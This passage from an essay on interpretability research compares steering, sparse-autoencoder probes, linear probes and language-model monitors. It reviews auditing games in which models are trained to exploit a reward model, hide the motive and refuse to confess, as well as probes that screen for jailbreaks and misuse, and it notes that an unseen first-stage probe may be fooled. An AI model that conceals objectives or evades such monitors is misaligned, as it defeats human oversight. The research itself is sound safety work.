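On steering, ReFT-r1, which the same paper introduced, trailed prompting by 0.35 overall. The gap widened with model size. At the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting 0.698. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other. If that trend continues, steering would trail prompting by even more on today's models, which follow instructions far better than either Gemma model does.

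Detection using the model's internals scored 0.013 higher, but this part of the benchmark is too easy to show much. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the words in the passages must often have been enough to identify the concept.

The methods also rank differently on detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues chose each concept's SAE entry by its accuracy on the training examples instead of by its label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly. LAT, the main reading method in *Representation Engineering*, did worse than a plain difference of averages on both tasks, though Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, which may work less well than pairing matched prompts.

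Wu and colleagues accept that shallow labels partly explain the SAEs' poor result. An automated pipeline wrote the labels for the Gemma Scope entries, and by their account these often describe single tokens where a broader idea would fit. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts as often fine-grained and unstructured because they came from SAE entries. If the labels were right, though, concepts taken from an SAE's own dictionary should favour the SAE.

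Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and matched each tag to SAE entries that were active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on the rest. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the top 50 matches. SAEs had originally scored below 0.2. With the new labels, they reached about 0.6 on several forums, the score Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher.

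This refutes the claim that SAEs barely steer at all, but the comparison with LoRA favours SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen tested concepts for which the SAE had a good entry, whereas an engineer who needs to suppress a particular behaviour can't choose the concept. They also took the LoRA figure from the earlier paper without training LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might well have scored higher on them too.

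The original LoRA figure may have been low in any case. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a new LoRA run on the benchmark's 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B, which scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in 2025. The new run tested four learning rates and used the results on the other 499 concepts to choose the rate for each one. Whatever its cause, the difference is larger than most of the cited gaps between methods on this benchmark.

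Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting performs better, but an engineer would still use the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen more or less agree, describing steering with SAE features as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production than in research.

The strongest reply to AxBench came from studying how prompts work. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and barely touched others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They replaced it with

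$$h' = h + \alpha \,\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w + b)\, z$$

where $z$ is the steering direction, $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The term in the middle is a small probe that decides how hard to push each token. A token for which $h \cdot w + b$ equals 2 moves by $2\alpha z$, and one for which it equals −1 doesn't move. In one version, training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ until the activations resemble those that the prompt produces.

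The best versions outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them, AxBench and a test of personas, so the 2025 verdict on steering now needs qualification. But the method learns to imitate a prompt that already works, so the developer has to develop that prompt first. Heyman and Vandeputte can drop the training examples in which the prompt failed, which they suggest may let the steered model outperform the prompted one. Steering is attractive in practice because attackers can override a prompt by inserting their own instructions, but a comparison under attack would have to show that the steered model holds up better.

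### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

SAEs might still be good for detection. The argument was that a classifier restricted to a few meaningful dictionary entries would have fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the training data than one that can weight every number in the activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

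To build an SAE probe, they took the entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum and turns it into a probability. They compared this probe with five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression. They chose conditions in which the SAE ought to help: as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, up to half the labels flipped at random, and test data that differed from the training data.

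Their measure, which they call the "quiver of arrows", asks what a practitioner gains from having SAE probes available:

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(P \cup \{\text{SAE probes}\}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(P)$$

AUC is another name for AUROC, $P$ is the set of ordinary classifiers, and each term is the test score of whichever classifier did best on separate validation data. $\Delta$ resembles the added value in combination, but it can be negative because the practitioner has to choose a classifier without seeing the test results. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.88 on the test, and an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on both, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and $\Delta$ is $-0.02$.

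With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance dropped slightly. There was no meaningful gain with scarce data or unequal classes either. Validation scores are misleading when labels are flipped or test data is shifted, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. The SAE probe did worse on average. In one failure they traced, an entry that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after they translated the phrase into French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages.

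An earlier team at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such a result could arise. When their probes read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probe use each SAE feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, its win rate rose to 19.6%. The ordinary probe was still reading only the last token, and once they gave it a learned way of weighting all the tokens, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, describes a recurring pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared when the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, looked hard for a strong baseline.

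*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every disagreement in this literature to pooling across tokens. A 2025 paper by Gallifant and colleagues that favours SAE probes also used different features, classifiers and baselines, so each result could be correct for its own set-up.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar outcome on a task much closer to safety. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks attached. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks, while the 3,850 examples in the hardest test used two others and included prompts from new sources. The researchers also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

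A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the hardest test. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 entries could, and they also did well on new examples of familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks, where the researchers had expected them to do especially well. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.002 lower on familiar data, and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data, than one trained on the activations themselves.

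Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had failed to learn the basic concepts that make up harmful intent, or whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few basic concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. In its tests on artificial data with known features, SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. They may recover a larger or smaller share from real activations.

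These negative results are less independent than they look. AxBench, the 113-dataset study and the harmful-intent study all relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs, and Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both Gemma Scope and the last two studies. Their involvement makes the results more credible, since they were reporting that their own tools did worse than simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones.

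### Probes against language-model monitors

Linear probes did so well in these studies that the natural next comparison is with a language model that reads the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify conversations in which a mistake could do harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B using conversations generated by GPT-4o, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, some of them prompted to do the task and others fine-tuned on the same generated conversations.

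The probes' average AUROC exceeded 0.91, comparable to that of models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest prompted models did better. The difference was clearer when false alarms had to be rare. When each method wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is accurate enough to be used alone. If 1,000 of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them and wrongly flag almost 10,000 others.

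The probe used about a million times less compute. It reuses activations that the model already computes while answering the user, so the only extra work is a small calculation per token. This figure assumes that whoever runs the probe already runs the model.

The sign of $M(c)$ therefore depends on the budget. With enough money to run a large language model on every conversation, it is −12 points at this false-alarm rate. With only enough for the probe, no language model can be run, so the probe is better by default. For budgets in between, McKenzie and colleagues scored every conversation with the probe, sent those with the least certain scores to a language model, and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model run on 40% of conversations in this way did as well as the same model run on all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe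 improved the result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But adding the probe to the strongest monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, saved money without raising the best score. That result looks more like the 80% case in the earlier example than the 92% case.

The researchers also report that probes overtook the best prompted model after some training on conversations from the same sources as the test datasets. They didn't give the fine-tuned language models these extra examples, so the result doesn't show which method makes better use of them. One probe also wrongly rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

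In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ran a related comparison at Anthropic. Anthropic had been screening for dangerous requests with separate classifier models, which are expensive. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The team tried to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on about 6,500 harmful ones, including 2,500 from people who had attacked an earlier system. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers of four sizes.

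Simply averaging the activations over a prompt worked badly, because a long harmless text drowned out a short dangerous passage. The better probe scored each token and kept a running average,

$$a_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, a_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, and it judged the prompt by the highest value that $a_t$ reached. The team also tried retraining only the last layer of the large model as a classifier. The accuracy measure covers false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and the costs are shares of the cost of running the main model. Anthropic kept its architecture secret, so the figures marked with an asterisk are illustrative.

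| Detector | Accuracy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | Below the smallest separate classifier (0.6% cost) | 0.1%* |
| Probe with running average | Between the separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% | 0.1%* |
| Probe after an added question about biological harm | About the same as the running average | 3% |
| Last layer retrained | About equal to the separate classifier costing 25% | 4.25%* |

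In this comparison, methods that use model internals clearly outperform small baseline classifiers from the same model family at low compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues caution that longer training would have made those classifiers stronger.

They also put a detector that uses little compute in front of the most accurate classifier, which uses the most. If the first stage uses $c_1$ compute per prompt, the second uses $c_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless prompts, the average compute per harmless prompt is $c_1 + f c_2$. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second stage uses as much as the main model, and $f$ is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute. In the experiment, using the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. At some settings, the two stages together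 were slightly more accurate than the second alone. A prompt counts as harmful only if both stages flag it, so this gain came from the first stage removing false alarms that the second would have raised.

In all of these results, the attackers didn't know the probes existed. The people who wrote the 2,500 attacks were trying to get past a different system. If an attack fools the low-compute first stage, the second stage never checks it.

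### The linear probe on both sides

The linear probe is the baseline in the SAE studies and the interpretability method in the monitoring studies. Smith and colleagues' score of 0.999 can therefore be listed as either a failure or a success for interpretability. Both descriptions are accurate, but they answer different questions. SAE probes and linear probes both read activations, so comparing them measures what the dictionary adds to the raw activations. The comparison doesn't measure $M(c)$, so it doesn't show that looking inside models is pointless.

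Other methods are just as hard to classify. Wu and colleagues counted LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, although it edits activations and, as Orgad and colleagues note, was inspired by interpretability findings. Counting it as an interpretability method instead shrinks the steering deficit on AxBench from 0.35 to 0.15. Anthropic's retrained last layer uses the model's internals but explains nothing about them. A strict reader could object that a linear probe also explains very little, but excluding probes on those grounds would remove most of the comparisons that interpretability has won.

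The best remedy is to choose the baseline to fit the question. If a developer wants to know whether access to internals is worth having, the baseline should be a prompted or fine-tuned language model. If a team wants to know whether an SAE is worth training, it should be a linear probe. In both cases the baseline needs as much tuning as the new method, because the result can depend heavily on it. The SAE win rate fell by more than half once the ordinary probe could read the whole text, and the LoRA score went from 0.64 to 0.914.

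### Tasks without labels or rivals

Every comparison so far began with a named concept and labelled examples. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results on SAEs apply only to this situation, and that SAEs are especially good at discovering concepts nobody has named.

Even the negative studies contain some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE entries best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other unintended formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry that distinguished ChatGPT text from human text but responded mostly to punctuation.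 In that dataset, the ChatGPT text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space.

Smith and colleagues then showed that an ordinary probe could also have led them to the flaw. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is evidence against the claim that only an SAE could have found the flaw, but by then they already knew what the flaw was. Confirming a discovery with a second tool is much easier than making it, and they doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. A proper test would give one group SAEs and another ordinary tools, and count what each finds in the same number of hours.

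The formula is also of little use where no rival method exists. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states of a model can be detected only from its activations. If a model had an aim that never affected its outputs during testing, every black-box method would score at chance, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would have a positive marginal value. But researchers can't calculate the probe's AUROC without knowing which models have the aim, and they can't learn this from the outputs. They can get around this by planting the aim themselves, as they do in auditing experiments.

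The top-down tradition passes the baseline test for low-compute monitoring, where probes outperform any other method that uses the same compute. But in steering, it has only recently produced a method that competes with a good prompt. The bottom-up tradition has not passed the test, because SAEs have rarely beaten linear probes at detecting known concepts and are still worse than prompting at steering, and none of these studies tested circuits against simpler methods.

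## Auditing experiments on models with planted flaws

Researchers test audits on models with planted flaws because nobody knows what an audit of a real model should find, so nobody can score it. They train a model to misbehave in a specific way and to conceal it, give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the investigators identify it. Researchers call the flawed model a "model organism" and the exercise an "auditing game". To test a tool, they run the game with and without it and compare the success rates.

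### A model that exploits its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the best-known model with a planted flaw for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this.

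*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the two stages of training. The first stage used a corpus that included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The other five can be used to check whether the model learned the general motive or only 47 separate habits.

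To succeed, an auditor has to identify the model's objective, not just notice a behavior it causes, such as putting chocolate in an omelette. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their techniques included SAEs, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits inspecting active features with helping teams identify the objective. The result is encouraging, but four teams using different techniques are too few to separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people using them.

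### Whether the training data gave the answer away

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents to run the game many times. Their agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. This result led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to worry that the first SAE had worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. They also worried that an SAE might miss concepts that are rare in its training data, including a motive that a model learned from information scattered across many documents.

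Their own experiment supports the first worry. Agents that could search only the first-stage corpus often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the misbehaviour came from the later stage and mostly looked there. So when auditors have the data, the baseline for any interpretability tool is text search, which works very well in this game.

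It is fair to use training data in an audit, because developers can search their own. But a naturally misaligned model's training data is unlikely to include a document that names its flaw. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues for trying to read the motive from the model itself because harmful data may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible for the problem.

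### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into text and then translates the text back into an activation. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation $h$ in place of one token, and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and outputs an estimate of $h$. Training minimises the average squared error

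$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\text{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\text{AR}$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor never receives $h$ itself, so it can do better than a fixed guess only if the text carries information about $h$.

Untrained copies fail at this, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stops. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to turn activations into these summaries and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, using the reconstruction error as feedback instead of the summaries. If one explanation of an activation leads to a squared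 error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes explanations like the first more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to recover more from the verbalizer's explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point, which helps to keep the text readable.

The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

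where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

A score of 0.7 means that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but its sentences could still be false. The score would be just as high if the two models had developed a private code. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

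Confabulation is a more serious problem. NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such a claim is false but close to the subject, so it can still help the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

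The researchers could measure this only for claims about the text the model had read, because they could check those against the text. Auditors mostly want claims about the model's motives, which can't be checked this way. According to Barez and colleagues, a verbalizer can also mislead by working out the original input from the activation and then inferring a plausible explanation from that input. They report that recent studies found this shortcut to be severe and common. An explanation produced this way gives an auditor no information beyond what the transcript provides.

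### The planted objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the reward-model game. Their auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had not learned about the original paper. It could prompt the flawed model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. They trained both interpretability tools on generic text that excluded the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the flawed model and so inherited whatever that model had learned from those documents.

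Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents with neither succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the first-stage corpus, where text search already worked. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

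This is the clearest evidence so far that a tool can read a planted motive from a model's activations without help from its training data. But the agents failed about six times out of seven. If ten independent audits each had a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or about 75%. Most of the ten reports would still be wrong, and the auditor would have to work out which to believe. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd habits to their causes, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

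The researchers also had an advantage that an auditor of a new model would lack. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rule because they thought the earlier version gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. That seems reasonable, but it means these success rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

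### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are an earlier tool of the same kind. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The user collects activations while the model processes some text, inserts them into a prompt at placeholder tokens, and asks a question in plain English. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation $h$ becomes

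$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the activation under study. The rescaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so that activations from different sources arrive at a similar strength. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 2, for example, the formula multiplies $v$ by five before adding it.

The oracles' roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment or truth, and requests to predict the words before or after the activations. None involved a model with a planted secret, but the oracles still recovered some secrets. Twenty of the test models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed encoded instructions without revealing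 them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52%. The best oracles matched or exceeded the strongest earlier method of any kind on three of four tasks.

In these tests, the researchers could ask a direct question because they already knew what sort of secret to look for. An NLA needs no question, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes its output stronger evidence, since a question about evaluation awareness, for example, gives an oracle a cue for guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some support for this argument. Its monitors were somewhat worse at picking out the correct account of an activation from an oracle's answer than from an NLA's explanation.

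Simple methods have again been hard to beat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well different methods could identify the narrow, harmful data a model had been fine-tuned on. A training-free method that uses the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations outperformed both oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on average. But NLAs scored well above an agent that could only talk to the model, so access to the internals did help.

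### Fifty-six flawed models

A test on one flawed model can favour a particular tool by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that only appears to solve impossible problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained every version not to confess, also in two ways. One method taught the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and a stricter one, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

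The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and use one additional tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: a helper model writes many openings and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
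| User sampling: the target writes what a user would say next, again from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: a helper model writes the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had undergone the milder training against confession. On these models, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had undergone the stricter training, the same tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. The target in the reward-model game also learned its motive partly from documents, so it may be the kind of model on which these tools do best.

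Even when a tool found the right evidence, it did not always help the agent. On the models that gave fake coding solutions, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering toward honesty made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. In other cases the agent used the evidence well. On an easier version of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, it found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either automated text completion or automated prefilling.

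The comparison has two weaknesses. The limit on how much the agent could write excluded tool outputs, so it didn't count the extra compute used by tools that ran a helper model on many prompts. Haiku 4.5 was also far from the strongest model available in 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect how researchers package a tool to matter less as agents improve. They did, however, filter and tune the white-box tools on 12 of the models before the main test.

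### Behaviour that nobody planted

Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have so far given interpretability agents no clear gains. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached that result on models with no planted flaws and extended it to NLAs and SAEs. Adam Karvonen, who led the study, also led the original work on oracles, so he was reporting a negative result about his own tool.

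The team collected odd behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the team renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled it. Each such experiment yields a question with a known answer, namely whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

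An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the answers without running the edits. It had the transcript and could consult an oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the tools changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings the researchers tried, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The researchers also let Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but that did not help either.

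They suggest a convincing reason. A planted flaw often shows up in the activations as something foreign, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for that. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually already in the prompt. The tools nearly always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA's output included an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

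One defence of NLAs is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of some behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the defence when someone has already noticed the behaviour, but NLAs could still help find behaviour that nobody has noticed.

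| Study | Target | Investigator | Compared with | Result for white-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, Chua and colleagues | Models with a planted secret or narrow harmful training | Mostly a direct question to the oracle | Earlier white-box and black-box methods | Equal to or better than the best on 3 of 4 tasks |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | One model with a planted motive | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Conversation, an SAE, data search | 12–15% with an NLA, under 3% without (no training data) |
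| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models with planted behaviours | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chat and automated prompting | Gains on the easiest models, losses on the hardest |
| Karvonen, Ong and colleagues | Ordinary models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Reading the transcript | No gain |

The results are compatible because recovering a secret that training has put into a model is a different task from predicting how a model will respond to an edited prompt. The last study also barred agents from editing prompts or steering the model, since either would have given away the answer, so it provides little evidence about those methods. Samuel Marks, who led the original game, co-wrote all four papers, so the field needs more replications by other researchers.

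### How the planting affects the result

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way researchers plant a flaw determines how easily tools find it. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in detection should then come mostly from the training method rather than the strength of the behaviour.

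An investigator using activation oracles found the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked the quirk into the original preference training instead of adding it in a separate round afterwards. When the team trained clean models on the answers of flawed ones, these "students" picked up the quirk, but the average success rate fell to 16.3%. One possible explanation is that the artificial text used to plant a flaw leaves a recognisable trace, which the students would not pick up because they learn only from the flawed model's ordinary answers. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model, so no single method gives a dependable measure of how hard auditing is.

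The more realistic method often produced flaws that were harder to find, which suggests that the usual auditing games are too easy. The strongest results also generally required a copy of the model from before the flaw was planted, and many real audits will not have an equivalent. But planted flaws could be harder to find than natural ones in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing their flaws, whereas users noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy without any tools. Nobody has a way to convert a success rate on planted flaws into one for natural flaws, and results from three harmless quirks in very small models are not enough to establish one.

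Auditing games also provide little evidence about false alarms. Every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so there is no penalty for never concluding that a model is sound. An auditor who never reached that conclusion would be useless for deciding whether to release a model. A better game would include both flawed and clean models and penalise auditors for reporting flaws in the clean ones.

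Top-down methods have a mixed record at finding planted flaws. Some steering vectors helped agents find hidden behaviours, but steering toward honesty led agents to investigate false confessions. Among bottom-up methods, SAEs helped in the original auditing game but gave little or no help in later tests with agents. None of these studies shows that tracing circuits helps an auditor find a planted flaw.

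## Monitors running in deployed products

Google and Anthropic both run probes on conversations that people have with their models. This is a different kind of evidence from an auditing experiment, because the operator pays to run the probe every day, hears from customers when it blocks harmless requests, and could have used a text classifier instead. If the operator keeps the probe, the probe presumably works on real traffic at a cost the company accepts. Continued use does not show that the probe describes the model's computations correctly or that it makes anyone safer. It is also weaker evidence than a purchase from an outside supplier would be, since both companies developed their own probes and gain from a reputation for safety.

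### Google's probes for cyber misuse

The fullest public account is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A security engineer checking code for weaknesses may write almost the same prompt as an attacker, and both prompts resemble ordinary programming requests, which are far more common. The researchers therefore scored each monitor by a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

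Earlier probes failed on long prompts. Anthropic's 2025 study found that averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short harmful passage, and Gemini prompts can contain about a million tokens. If 100 tokens score 10 each and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless text. In the experiment, an averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, and a probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88%. Anthropic's running-average probe, which scores a prompt by its highest running average, missed under 2% of these attacks but wrongly flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, presumably because a million tokens give harmless text many chances to produce one high value.

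Training on long prompts helped, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations do not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The team wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One candidate, MultiMax, first passes each token's activation through a small network to get $y_j$, then computes

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

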